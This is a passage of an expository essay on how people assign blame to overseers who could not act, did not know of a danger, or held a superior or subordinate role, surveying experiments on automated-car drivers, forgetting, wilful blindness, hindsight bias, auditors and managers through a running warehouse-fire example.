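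So it remains unclear whether an overseer still has a duty she cannot fulfil, and the answer depends partly on what people mean by "obligated". The two teams' results agree much more closely on blame. When participants accepted that Jessica could not have saved both swimmers, few of them blamed her much.

### Causing one's own inability

People can also make themselves unable to act. Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, tested how others judge such cases with a story about Adams, who promises to meet a friend for lunch at noon, a thirty-minute drive away. Adams decides that he doesn't want to go and stays at home until 11:45, when he can no longer arrive on time. Sixty percent of participants agreed that at 11:45 he still ought to meet his friend at noon. When the inability was not the person's fault, as when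 a car broke down, most participants did not think the person still ought to keep the promise.

Chituc and colleagues also found that judgments about what a person ought to do correlated with judgments of blame rather than ability. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher on the team, told The Duke Chronicle in *Researchers question Kant's 'ought implies can' principle* (2016) that many people think this is unfair, but he believes morality works this way. Kurthy and colleagues reanalysed data from one of the team's later experiments, keeping only participants who accepted that the person was unable to act. In that group, "ought" ratings correlated with both blame (r = 0.40) and ability (r = 0.32). Kurthy and colleagues also suspect that Adams's odd behaviour towards a friend led some participants to misread the question.

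A supervisor who gives away her key to avoid making her rounds is like Adams. If the company never gave her a key, she is more like the driver whose car broke down. Supervisors who forget their keys fall somewhere in between, and we can't tell from these stories how people would judge them, because Adams stayed at home on purpose. Observers can also consider decisions made before the night of the fire. A supervisor covering three buildings can't be in all of them at once, but perhaps she should have refused to cover all three.

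### Controls without the time to use them

Jessica could not have saved both swimmers however well she did her job. Many overseers' cases are less clear because they have a brake or an override that would work if they used it in time. Drivers of partially automated cars are a common example. They have to watch the car while it drives itself for long stretches, and take over at once if it fails.

It is hard to stay alert while watching a machine that rarely fails, and a driver who has lost track of the road needs time to understand what is happening. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* found that drivers reacted faster in more urgent situations, but operated the car more abruptly and took over less well.

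Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, recruited 250 people with driving licences online through Prolific. Each participant read one of five stories about Robyn, whose car drives itself without trouble for a long time, then reaches a situation it can't handle and prompts her to take over immediately. She fails, and the car crashes. In one story she had been watching attentively. In the other four she had been distracted for a short or long period, either by using the entertainment system or by her mind wandering. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how aware Robyn was of the situation and whether she could take control successfully. They then rated how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer each were for the accident.

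Participants held Robyn primarily responsible. In the statistical model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points lower than hers and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower. Participants understood that distraction made her less aware and less able to take over, but they didn't excuse her for it. A ten-point difference in her perceived ability corresponded to a difference of only 0.7 points in her responsibility, which was not significantly different from zero. Participants also didn't shift responsibility to the manufacturer when they thought she was less able to act. They did not judge her significantly less harshly when her mind wandered than when she decided to look for a podcast.

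These results are weaker evidence about unavoidable crashes than the paper's title implies. None of the stories stated that Robyn could not have prevented the crash. The researchers judged, from other research on drivers, that it was unreasonable to expect her to prevent it. Distraction also makes her less able to respond but gives people something to blame her for, and these two effects can cancel out. The question about responsibility was deliberately broad and covered legal, causal, moral and role responsibility, so some participants may have meant only that watching the car was her job. Still, when Robyn was attentive, she had done nothing obviously wrong before the car handed over control, and there was no sign that participants shifted responsibility to the manufacturer in that case either.

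In four experiments by Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, reported in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, people assigned more responsibility to a human who in theory could have taken over, even when that person lacked the time or ability to do so. The American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control* describes related surveys of Norwegians about surgical robots, automated readings of X-rays and automated financial decisions. In each case, participants blamed the manufacturer or hospital more than the human operator, but the option of a manual override reduced the institution's share. The option therefore seems to shift blame towards the operator, though the operator does not always receive the most blame.

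Other research suggests that formal control matters. *Attention all 'drivers' (2022)* reports that blame for a crash varied with the level of automation but not with what the "driver" was doing at the time. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, surveyed 1,657 people in China and South Korea about crashes in which the human was a supervisor, a backup driver or only a passenger. Participants assigned less responsibility to the human as automation increased, partly because they thought the human had less control. People seem to blame someone less when her role gives her less control, but they don't reliably do so when she has a steering wheel but no time to use it.

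Some people still blame a driver who has no controls. In *Blame of crash causation across varying levels of vehicle automation (2019)*, 37.4% of the undergraduates sampled blamed the driver even when the car was fully automated.

The same tendency appears among people who might one day have to answer for such a crash. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, about ambulances whose crews would not have to touch the steering wheel or pedals. Twenty-one said that the onboard crew would be most responsible for a crash during ordinary driving, and 19 said so for emergency driving. Only eight and nine respectively named the automated system or its manufacturer. The 18 who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the total responsibility on average.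 One respondent would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash that happened while the system was driving. The sample was tiny, and the question concerned "operational responsibility" rather than blame, so the answers may reflect how firefighters see their job more than whom they would condemn. (In *Don't blame me (2026)*, people monitoring a simulated drone felt less responsible themselves when an AI left them only one option.)

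### Why the excuse might fail

Observers may overestimate what a person could have done, even when told that the person was unable to act. In Kurthy and colleagues' version of the pond story, a man can't save the girl because his whole body is suddenly paralyzed. Almost all of the 41 participants agreed at first that he was literally unable to save her, but 11 then said that he was still obligated to. About half of those 11 explained their answer by treating the paralysis as fear that he could overcome. The 11 gave him an average blame rating of 4.91 out of 7, compared with 1.93 among the others.

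Overestimation can't be the whole explanation for Robyn's case, though, because participants who thought she was less able to take over held her just as responsible. Even those participants may have overestimated her ability. Few participants mentioned slow human reactions or how easily drivers get distracted. Beckers and colleagues had not told them about the research on these problems, so it is unclear whether people who knew about it would blame her less.

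Alternatively, people may blame the overseer for an earlier decision, such as buying the car or taking the job. Many people who judged Robyn said she had chosen to use an automated car and should have known what that required of her. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) provides better evidence for this explanation from seven experiments with 2,668 participants. The experiments compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. None of the three controlled the vehicle, and each vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way. Participants still assigned more responsibility to the people using driverless vehicles. They expected these people to foresee what might happen, although they didn't think these people had more control.

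On this explanation, it doesn't matter that the person couldn't act at the moment of the crash, because people blame her for something she did while she still had a choice. This resembles the judgment of Adams at 11:45, except that he intended to miss lunch, while a person who boards a driverless taxi doesn't intend to injure a pedestrian. But people don't always have much choice about taking on a role. A company can put an employee in charge of a machine that she would never have chosen to supervise, and people sometimes blame new leaders for harm done before they took over.

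Another explanation, based on Alicke's theory, is that people who want to blame the overseer exaggerate her control to justify it. If so, they should rate her as more able to prevent the harm when they are angrier, even if the facts are the same. The people who judged Robyn did not fit this pattern, since they held her highly responsible while acknowledging that distraction had made her less able to act. However, they rated her ability before her responsibility, which may have made it harder to adjust their view of the facts to fit a verdict.

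Some of Kurthy and colleagues' results fit Alicke's theory better. The share of participants who insisted that the person had an obligation despite being unable to meet it rose from less than 1% for the missed airport pick-up to 14% for the broken glass, 21% for the drowning swimmer and 27% for the drowning girl. The researchers suggest that people may be more reluctant to accept that nothing could be done when more is at stake. But the stories also differ in other ways, including whether the person made a promise, had a job to do or was just passing by.

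The evidence currently favours the view that people blame drivers and passengers for an earlier decision, because the 2024 experiments measured foreseeability and perceived control separately. It is less clear how far this applies to employees. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found that people blamed humans and machines more when they broke a norm than when they followed one, which suggests that what an overseer does after accepting the role still affects how much people blame her.

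### Ten seconds or ten minutes

Suppose that the warehouse has a sensor that sets off an alarm in the supervisor's office when chemicals start to react. A button on her desk covers the shelf in foam. She needs 20 seconds to work out which shelf is affected and two more to press the button. She can prevent the fire only if

time between alarm and fire ≥ time to understand the alarm + time to act

The right-hand side, the time she needs to prevent the fire, is 22 seconds. If she has ten minutes and ignores the alarm, she can't plead inability. If she has ten seconds, she is 12 seconds short, so on the path model she should escape blame for not pressing the button. Her control is nominal, even though the button works, she is allowed to press it, and an inquiry could truthfully report that she had the means to stop the fire.

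The explanations for why people might blame her anyway make different predictions about what would help her:

| If people blame the ten-second supervisor because... | they should blame her less when... |
|---|---|
| they overestimate what she could do | they watch the ten seconds in real time and try to identify the shelf themselves |
| she accepted the role | her employer gave her the job that evening, without a choice or a warning about the sensor |
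| they want to blame someone | the driver escapes with a minor burn, although the alarm and the delay are the same |

Her earlier conduct could also affect whether people excuse her. If the sensor gives ten minutes' warning but she muted it until the last ten seconds because the noise annoyed her, she is like Adams, who waited at home until 11:45. People would probably blame her for muting it, even though she could do nothing by the time she heard the alarm.

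If the company bought a cheap sensor that gives only ten seconds' warning, the company caused the shortage of time. Without the button, it would be fairly obvious that the supervisor could not have stopped the fire from her office. The results on manual modes suggest that adding the button would increase her share of the blame, even though it would not improve her chance of preventing the fire.

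## Are overseers blamed for what they did not know?

People do blame overseers who were unaware of a danger, but how much depends on why they were unaware. On the night of the warehouse fire, the supervisor may have had the key, the time and the authority to move the chemicals, but no idea that they were on the same shelf. Her ignorance could have come about in at least four ways:

- The supplier put the wrong label on a drum. She checked the shelf and saw nothing wrong, and nobody could have seen anything wrong without opening the drum.
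- She meant to check the shelf at ten o'clock, took a phone call, and forgot.
- She never arranged for anyone to check how workers stored chemicals, and the risk of a fire didn't occur to her.
- A worker told her about an odd smell near the shelf. She suspected a problem, but investigating might have delayed the morning deliveries, so she stayed in her office.

On the path model, the mislabelled drum excuses the supervisor completely, because she could not have foreseen the fire. The other three cases may involve culpable ignorance, which is ignorance that is one's own fault. The supervisor who stayed in her office was also wilfully blind, because she deliberately avoided confirming what she suspected.

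Forgetting to check and failing to set up checks are forms of negligence. According to research summarised by Murray, Krasich and colleagues in *Mental control and attributions of blame for negligent wrongdoing*, people think of a negligent person as someone who knows that such conduct is risky in general, but doesn't realise that hers is about to cause harm and doesn't want it to. A supervisor who forgets to check a chemical shelf usually knows that some chemicals are dangerous together. One who never set up checks may not know even that, though her employer would probably expect her to.

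### Tracing ignorance to an earlier choice

In her 1983 paper "Culpable Ignorance", the philosopher Holly Smith divided cases of harm done through ignorance into two acts. First, a person fails to learn something she should have, which Smith called the benighting act. Later, because of that ignorance, she unknowingly does harm. In one of Smith's examples, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen, because he hasn't read a recent journal article about the danger. Smith asked whether he is to blame for the injury or only for neglecting his reading.

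On the tracing account, a person is to blame for what she does in ignorance only if her ignorance resulted from an earlier wrong choice. The best argument for this is that someone who acts in ignorance may do what a conscientious person with the same beliefs would do. If the doctor thinks the oxygen is safe, he has no reason to withhold it, so any fault must lie in how he came to think so. The account works well for the supervisor who stayed in her office, because her choice to stay there kept her ignorant.

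Tracing works less well for the supervisor who forgot. She did nothing wrong by answering the phone, and she never decided to skip the check. *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting* (2018) argues that people can be responsible even for forgetting they could not control, and that tracing does not cover every case. A defender of tracing could reply that the supervisor should have set an alarm for ten o'clock, but failing to set one was a wrong choice only if she had some reason to think she would forget.

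Gideon Rosen, another philosopher, accepts tracing and draws a sceptical conclusion from it. His argument, which he published in two papers in 2003 and 2004, goes roughly like this:

1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it resulted from some earlier wrong for which she is to blame.
3. Either she knew that the earlier conduct was wrong, or she was ignorant of that too, in which case the first two steps apply again.
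4. She is therefore to blame only if, at some point, she did something that she believed at the time to be wrong, all things considered.

Rosen thinks we can rarely be confident that someone met this last condition. People who neglect a duty have often persuaded themselves that it can wait. The supervisor who never set up checks may have thought the shift roster was more urgent, because her training had barely mentioned storage. If she never thought "I ought to arrange this, and I'm not going to", Rosen's argument gives us no grounds to blame her.

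The argument is persuasive because each step sounds fair and it is hard to say what the supervisor should have done differently, given what she believed. The main objection is that it would excuse too many people, including nearly everyone we now call negligent. Critics take this as evidence that one of the steps is false. They usually reject the assumption that blame must trace back to something the person knew was wrong when she did it.

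### Failing to notice what one could have noticed

George Sher argues in *Who Knew?* (2009) that people can be responsible for wrongs they didn't recognise. In his best-known example, a mother goes to collect her children from school on a hot day and leaves the family dog in the car. She has to deal with a complicated problem at the school and forgets the dog, which suffers in the heat. She made no wrong choice, but many people think she is to blame. On Sher's account, a person in her position can be responsible if she had evidence that should have alerted her, and if her failure to respond to it came from the attitudes and dispositions that make her the person she is.

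Randolph Clarke, whose example is a man who forgets to buy milk on the way home, puts more emphasis on ability. He thinks a lapse can be blameworthy if it falls below a standard we can reasonably apply to someone with that person's mental abilities. The best argument for this kind of view is that it explains why we treat the forgetful supervisor differently from the one with the mislabelled drum. The forgetful supervisor had a working memory, had planned the check herself, and had probably remembered it on other nights, while the other supervisor could not have discovered the danger by paying more attention.

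Critics reply that a general ability to remember does not give a person control over whether she remembers on a particular night. Once she has forgotten the check, she can't decide to recall it, because she would already have to be thinking about it. Blaming her seems to punish bad luck. Capacity theorists can answer that people notice most things without deciding to, and that we still reasonably expect a competent supervisor to notice them.

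The three positions lead to different judgments of the supervisors:

| Supervisor | Tracing account | Rosen's argument | Capacity view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled by the label | Not to blame | Not to blame | Not to blame |
| Forgot to check | To blame only if an earlier wrong choice led to the lapse | Almost never to blame | To blame if someone with her abilities should have remembered |
| Never set up checks | To blame if she wrongly put off learning about the risk | To blame only if she believed she was neglecting a duty | To blame if she could and should have seen the need |
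| Avoided looking | To blame for staying in her office | To blame only if she believed that staying there was wrong | To blame, since she could easily have found out |

Rosen's argument may excuse even the supervisor who avoided looking, if she had convinced herself that the smell was somebody else's problem.

### Is forgetting an excuse?

Philosophers on several sides of this dispute claim that their view fits ordinary judgment. Murray, Murray and colleagues tested two kinds of theory in *Responsibility for Forgetting*. Capacity theories imply that people should blame someone less when circumstances make it harder for her to remember. "Valuational" theories hold a person responsible for conduct that expresses what she cares about. Chandra Sripada, who defends a valuational theory, thinks that a grandmother who forgets to call her grandson on his birthday is not morally responsible for forgetting.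 In a more serious case that Murray and colleagues describe, a Texas father forgot to take his daughter to daycare and left her in a hot car, where she died. They report that about 37 American children a year died this way from 1998 onwards.

Their participants read about much less serious lapses. In the first two studies, with 281 and 399 people, a man called Randy promises to buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake on his way home. He gets a phone call, thinks about it on the way, and drives past the shop without stopping. The researchers varied how much he cared about the ingredients and how stressful the call was. In one version of the second study, he learns that he will lose his job. In a less stressful version, he learns that he probably won't get a promotion that would have paid for a holiday.

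Participants generally held Randy at least somewhat responsible, even when he cared about the cake and was under stress. Stress lowered blame, accounting for about 5% of the variation in the first study and 15% in the second, after controlling for how much he cared. Caring accounted for about 3% in each. In the third study, 387 people read a story in which Randy forgets to submit a travel form at work. In one version he has just heard that his father is in hospital, and in the other his brother has turned down a football ticket. Stress accounted for 36% of the variation in blame in this study, and caring had no significant effect.

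These results fit capacity theories better, but the comparison in the third study doesn't isolate capacity. Participants may have excused Randy because a sick father is a good reason to stop thinking about a form, whether or not he could have remembered it. The stories also provide little evidence about people whose role requires them to care, because Murray and colleagues deliberately avoided such roles. They point out that a parent can't excuse neglect by saying that she doesn't care about her children; an overseer can't use that excuse either.

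The later experiments by Murray, Krasich and colleagues deal with the first problem by keeping Randy's thoughts the same. On his drive home, he thinks about a performance review, a presentation and a conversation with his supervisor. In one version his mind is wandering and he could easily return to what he was doing. In the other he is worrying and can't easily stop. The 104 participants gave him an average blame rating of 5.66 out of 7 when his mind was wandering and 4.45 when he was worrying. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the travel form and 118 people, the averages were 6.00 and 5.21. So people blame someone moderately less when he can't easily control his attention. Participants did not make a significant allowance for this when judging Robyn, the driver of the automated car.

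How people judge a lapse may also depend on how easily they can imagine the person avoiding it. In another of these experiments, 363 people read that Randy had left either ice cream in a hot car or his youngest child in a shopping trolley. Those who thought it would have been easier for him to remember blamed him more, and this accounted statistically for the link between his perceived control and blame. In a different experiment with 256 people, those who had just described their own failures to pay attention blamed Randy less than those who had described trips to the grocery store (5.21 against 5.69 on the average of fault and blame ratings). But the difference was no longer significant when the researchers added ratings of guilt and moral responsibility to the score.

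*Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 6,181 participants. In ordinary circumstances, people who said they had failed because they forgot received more blame than they otherwise would have, because participants tended to think that they could and should have prevented it. Forgetting reduced blame when the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment that made remembering harder.

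A supervisor who says she forgot the shelf may therefore harm her own case, while one who set an alarm that failed to go off has a better excuse. A supervisor who never set up checks can't point to any such effort. *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) cites work by Arunima Sarin and Fiery Cushman, who found that people punish negligence less when the negligent person had taken reasonable precautions beforehand. None of this research directly compares a supervisor who forgets a check with one who never arranged any.

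### Choosing not to look

In 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the US Senate that the company should have known that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data. Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that this was in effect "willful blindness". The accusation implies that choosing not to know is worse than just not knowing, and experiments suggest that most people agree.

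Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues (2023), in *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing*, gave 201 people stories about chief executives deciding whether to launch a profitable product. In one story, the product is a fertiliser containing an enzyme that could harm wildlife. A new study shows that it does. The chief executive, Taylor, reads a research report that either leaves out the study, mentions it without giving its findings, or gives the findings. When the report only mentions the study, Taylor either looks it up or decides not to. Taylor then approves the fertiliser, and it kills wildlife. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how responsible Taylor was and how likely Taylor had thought the harm was. The researchers' statistical model implies these averages across the stories:

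| What the chief executive knew | Responsibility | Perceived expectation of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know, because the report left out the study | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Did not know, having decided not to look at the study | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Knew from the report | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Knew from looking up the study | 9.4 | 8.8 |

Participants rated a chief executive who avoided the study 1.7 points more responsible than one who was innocently ignorant, but about 1.5 points less responsible than one who knew. Even the innocently ignorant chief executive got 6.2, which seems high. However, every version mentions that the enzyme might harm wildlife, so the chief executive had some warning. Participants also rated responsibility rather than blame.

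The extra 1.7 points may arise because people doubt that the person was really ignorant. The second experiment tested this with 395 people by stating how likely the chief executive thought the harm was. Participants no longer thought that the chief executive who avoided the study expected more harm, but they still held that person about 0.9 points more responsible. They also thought that this person would have been more likely to launch the product even with full knowledge. When a third experiment stated what the chief executive would have done with that knowledge, the gap shrank again.

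People also judge the ignorant person's character. In *Why blame the ostrich?*, Kirfel and Hannikainen (2023) based two experiments on *United States v. Jewell*, an American drug-smuggling case in which the defendant had deliberately avoided checking what he was carrying. Participants treated his ignorance as partly equivalent to knowledge if he suspected that he was involved in a crime, even if the suspicion was unreasonable or false. According to Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, participants also expected such defendants to steal if given the chance to divide some money, but expected unsuspecting defendants to share it fairly.

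These findings suggest that the odd smell strongly affects how people judge the supervisor who stayed in her office. Without it, she would just be someone who didn't know. Her reasons for not checking matter too. Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan cite research in which people blamed wilfully ignorant people less when the information was costly to get. People might therefore excuse the supervisor more if examining the shelf meant shutting down the warehouse than if it only meant walking down the corridor. Omission bias might also make people blame her less than the chief executives and the smuggler, because they went on to act and she did not.

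Avoiding knowledge may still benefit an overseer, because people judge it less harshly than knowing about a danger and doing nothing. Many people take advantage of this leniency when their own money is at stake. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know* describes an analysis of 22 studies with more than 6,000 participants, in which about 40% chose not to learn how their decisions would affect others. An overseer who expects to ignore bad news has a similar reason not to ask for it.

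In American law, wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court required that a defendant believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Simons (2022) points out that the decision glosses over differences between courts. In an earlier case, *United States v. Heredia*, an appeals court did not require proof of deliberate avoidance. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, does not require it either. A vague suspicion about a smell would not meet the Supreme Court's test, though it might be enough for many of Kirfel and Hannikainen's participants.

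### Judging foreseeability after the fire

Whether a supervisor should have known about a danger depends on what she could have learned before the harm occurred. The people judging her already know that it occurred, and hindsight bias can make the warning signs seem clearer to them than they were at the time. This bias matters when an inquiry or a court applies a "should have known" standard, as some courts do to military commanders.

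Suppose a strange smell in a warehouse leads to a fire once in 200 times. The other 199 times, when a supervisor ignores the smell, no fire follows and nobody reviews her decision. After the one fire, investigators find a worker's warning about the smell in the record and may treat it as an obvious sign. But given what she knew that evening, the chance of a fire was still 0.5%, even though one happened. That might have been enough to require a check, since looking at a shelf takes little effort.

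Dixon (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases*, describes two experiments on hindsight. In one, participants judged a shopping-centre manager who had not warned customers about a wet floor. Those who knew that a woman had slipped and fallen found the danger more foreseeable and blamed the manager more. In the other, participants read about a hazardous stretch of railway. Some decided whether trains should be allowed to run on it. Others learned that a train had derailed and spilled toxic material, and decided whether the railway had been negligent. The second group rated the accident more foreseeable and favoured punitive damages. The two groups answered different questions, so hindsight may not fully explain the difference in their judgments.

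Dixon's own experiments, reported in a master's thesis, concern parents. American juries had recently convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley over a school shooting in which their son killed four classmates, and Dixon wanted to know whether hindsight bias affects such verdicts. Participants who knew the outcome of a crime gave higher estimates of its probability, as expected, but they did not judge the parent to be more negligent or more culpable.

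Character had a clearer effect. In Dixon's second experiment, participants punished a drug dealer more harshly than a hunter for the same negligence with a gun. In the third, participants also gave harsher punishments to mothers who had behaved in socially disapproved ways. This fits Alicke's view that people who dislike someone look for reasons to blame them. Details of an overseer's private life could therefore affect how people judge a missed warning.

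### Auditors who looked and missed the fraud

External auditors, accountants from outside a company who examine its financial statements, are a useful example because they neither commit the fraud they fail to detect nor manage the people who do, yet looking for fraud is part of their job. In the United States, *AS 2401*, a standard from the PCAOB, which regulates company audits, addresses their duty to plan an audit to obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no significant misstatement from error or fraud.

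In an experiment published in 2010, Andrew Reffett found that people evaluating a case of undetected fraud were more likely to hold the auditors liable for damages if the auditors had identified that fraud as a risk and investigated it. For example, if a company's managers invented sales, auditors who had investigated the risk of false sales but missed the fraud could be blamed more than auditors who had neither identified the risk nor investigated it. *No Good Deed Goes Unpunished?* (Reffett, 2011), a summary of the experiment for practising accountants, discusses what this could mean for auditors who follow the rules.

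Reffett's (2007) doctoral dissertation on the same question, *Can Identifying and Investigating Fraud Risks Increase Auditors' Liability*, draws on attribution theory, which concerns how people explain events, and norm theory, which holds that people judge an event partly by comparing it with alternatives they can easily imagine. It is easier to imagine an auditor examining one more invoice and finding the fraud if she has already opened the sales ledger than if she never thought about sales. The ice-cream experiment is consistent with this, since people blamed Randy more when they thought he could easily have remembered.

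This creates a bad incentive. An auditor's chance of being held liable for a fraud is

chance of missing the fraud × chance of being held liable if she misses it

In a hypothetical example, an auditor who doesn't investigate misses a fraud 80% of the time, and jurors hold her liable in 40% of those cases, so her overall risk of liability is 32%. If she investigates, she misses the fraud only 60% of the time, but jurors hold her liable in 60% of those cases. Her risk rises to 36%, even though the public is safer. Investigating would lower her risk only if it cut her chance of missing the fraud to below about 53%. A supervisor who writes down every odd smell could face the same problem, because each note becomes evidence of what she knew.

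Auditors may not be safer if they look away, for several reasons. The standard requires them to consider fraud, so an auditor who does nothing breaches a duty, and the other side's lawyer can tell the jury so. Each of Reffett's evaluators also judged only one version, so those who read about the auditors who never looked couldn't compare them with a more diligent team. At a trial, a lawyer can describe what a careful audit would have involved. And people blamed someone who was forgetful or negligent less if that person had made an effort beforehand, so effort doesn't always count against a person.

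Reffett's comparison also changed two things at once. *The Relative Effects of Identifying Versus Investigating Fraud Risks on Evaluators' Assessments* points out that this leaves unclear how much of the extra liability came from identifying the risk and how much from investigating it. If most of it comes from identifying the risk, an auditor who has already written the risk down has little to lose by investigating. If she doesn't investigate, she is in the same position as the supervisor who heard about the smell and stayed in her office, and people may well judge her more harshly than an auditor who investigated and found nothing.

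## Who is blamed more, the superior or the subordinate?

People usually blame a superior more than a subordinate when both took part in the same harmful decision, but they often blame the subordinate more when the superior did nothing except hold the position. Giving an order can shift some of the blame to the superior, and delegating a decision can shift some to the subordinate.

The worker who shelved the chemicals answers to the warehouse supervisor, who answers to the manager of the whole site.

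### Roles and deeds

Hamilton argued in 1978 that different positions call for different standards, and she complained that psychologists had studied what people did but neglected what others expected of them. Hamilton and Sanders (1995), in *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace*, restate her view that responsibility depends on both what a person does or fails to do and the obligations of their role. The worker's acts and obligations largely coincide, since his job is to put the chemicals in the right place and people judge him mainly by where he put them. The supervisor's job includes watching him, so people can judge her by what happened on the shelf even if she never went near it.

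In an earlier working paper, *Paradoxes in Responsibility Attribution*, Hamilton (1976) argued that a superior could be both less and more responsible than a subordinate for the same act. Superiors are usually further from the harm, and orders become more general towards the top of a hierarchy. A general who announces a policy of "search and destroy" has not told anyone to kill the people of a particular village, so it is hard to infer that he intended a massacre there. He is causally less responsible than the soldiers who fired. But his role obliges him to know what his troops are doing and to restrain them, and by that standard he is more responsible than they are.

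Hamilton suspected, though, that people hold a superior with no causal involvement responsible only if the superior is very senior. If so, people would be less likely to blame a shift supervisor than a chief executive for a fire that neither had anything to do with. At the time she knew of no systematic research on the question.

*The Effect of Social Status on Blame Judgments* (Carroll, 2018) summarises a 1987 study by Thomas Shultz and colleagues in which participants read four stories about one person harming another. Each story included a third person, who was either the wrongdoer's superior or an equal. When the third person was a superior, participants held them morally responsible for the wrongdoer's actions. Haidt and Baron found something similar with a story about a construction worker who causes an accident after a colleague fails to warn him of a danger. Participants viewed the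 colleague more negatively when he was the worker's boss than when he was a peer or a junior.

In these studies, only the position of the person who failed to act changed, so they are good evidence that authority adds to blame. But they compare a superior with an equal who also failed to act, so they don't show whether people blame the silent boss more than the worker who caused the accident.

Rank may also affect what people assume about the facts. Carroll asked 246 students about people of different rank who had brought about something harmful. They blamed a chief executive more than an ordinary member of staff. They also thought that the chief executive had acted more intentionally, known more and been better able to prevent the harm. In the terms of the path model, seniority may therefore increase blame by making people assume a greater capacity to prevent harm as well as a stronger obligation.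 This assumption will often be wrong in a large organisation, where the person in charge may know less about a particular shelf than anyone who works beside it. (Carroll's study was an undergraduate thesis, and 207 of the 246 participants were women, so it needs repeating with a broader sample.)

### A manager and a technician

Kai Kaspar and colleagues compared a boss and an employee in two studies published in 2016, one in Germany and one in the United Arab Emirates. Participants read about a company activity that the two carried out together, with a good or bad side effect. In both countries, participants gave the employee less blame than the boss for bad effects and more praise for good ones. But the boss always made the decision, so participants may have seen him as the main cause.

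Willemsen and colleagues designed their story about the cheaper spare part to test this explanation. In half of the versions, the manager leaves the decision to the technician. If people blame managers only because managers make the decisions, the technician should receive more of the blame when he decides.

The technician received slightly more blame when he made the decision than when the manager did, but still significantly less than the manager. The manager received about the same blame whoever decided. Participants had understood who made the decision, because they rated the manager as more of a cause than the technician when the manager decided, and rated them with no significant difference when the technician did. So two people with about equal causal ratings received different amounts of blame, apparently because of their positions.

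Unlike blame, praise was greater for the technician than for the manager when the spare part reduced emissions, although this difference was only a trend when the technician had made the decision. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that people expect a manager to consider the public, so helping the environment exceeds expectations for a technician but not for a manager.

The researchers were more surprised that the manager seemed just as much of a cause after delegating the decision. They suggest that participants thought he could still have overruled the technician, whereas a technician can't normally overrule a manager. If this is right, part of the manager's blame was for failing to use his authority to stop someone else.

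But the experiment does not isolate failure to prevent harm, because the manager takes part in the decision in every version. Even when the technician decides, the manager has proposed the part, knows that it will increase emissions, and says that he doesn't care about harming the environment. The manager also has wider powers than the technician, outranks him, and faces higher moral expectations, and any of these differences could explain the result. Stories about two managers or two technicians of equal rank could separate these explanations.

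In *Allocating Moral Responsibility to Multiple Agents*, Gantman, Sternisko and colleagues tested how making decisions affects blame when there is no explicit hierarchy. Their first experiment was based on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The 144 participants read about three companies with invented names and rated how much each was to blame, from 0 to 100. On average, they gave 79 to the company that made the decisions about installing a faulty rig, 61 to the company that installed it, and 46 to the rig's owner. However, the deciding company had also failed to trigger the rig's fail-safe, which may account for some of its blame.

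Their other experiments concerned a chairman who chooses a profitable programme and a vice-president who carries it out. These are the averages of participants' ratings of blame or praise and of intention, again out of 100:

| Experiment | Effect on the environment | Chairman | Vice-president |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 participants | Harmed | 78 | 77 |
| 56 participants | Helped | 44 | 75 |
| 164 participants | Harmed | 73 | 64 |
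| 164 participants | Helped | 29 | 54 |

The chairman was blamed at most moderately more than the vice-president when things went badly, but received far less credit when they went well. The larger experiment is the better guide because it also made clear that the programme was the chairman's own idea. Participants who blamed the superior more still blamed the subordinate, and someone who only carries out a decision can expect a good deal of blame.

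### Dogs, robots, children and employees

All of these superiors helped decide what happened. Washington and Friedman (2025), in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, studied people who took no part in what someone or something under their authority did. In their first experiment, 165 Americans read about Kenny, who is at a park with Ari. Ari wanders off and meets a boy who has dropped his teddy bear in a pond. Ari either returns the bear or runs away with it. Participants imagined Ari as Kenny's pet, robot, child and employee in turn, and rated on a seven-point scale whether Ari or Kenny deserved more praise or blame.

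When Ari was a pet, a child or a robot, participants leaned much more towards Kenny when assigning blame for the theft than when assigning praise for the good deed. The difference was 2.4 points for pets, 1.7 for children and 1.5 for robots. When Ari was an employee, the difference was not significant, and participants mostly gave both the praise and the blame to Ari.

Kenny could be accused of carelessness for leaving Ari unattended in a public place, so Washington and Friedman moved the second experiment to a gated backyard. Ari attacks a man who comes in, either a criminal or an elderly neighbour with dementia. This time, 179 participants rated Ari and the person in charge, now called Jim, separately. They blamed Jim about a point more than Ari when Ari was a pet or a robot, and blamed the two about equally when Ari was Jim's eleven-year-old child. In all three cases, they praised Ari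 more than Jim for stopping the criminal. When Ari was a security guard Jim employed, they gave Ari 1.6 points more blame and 2.3 points more praise than Jim.

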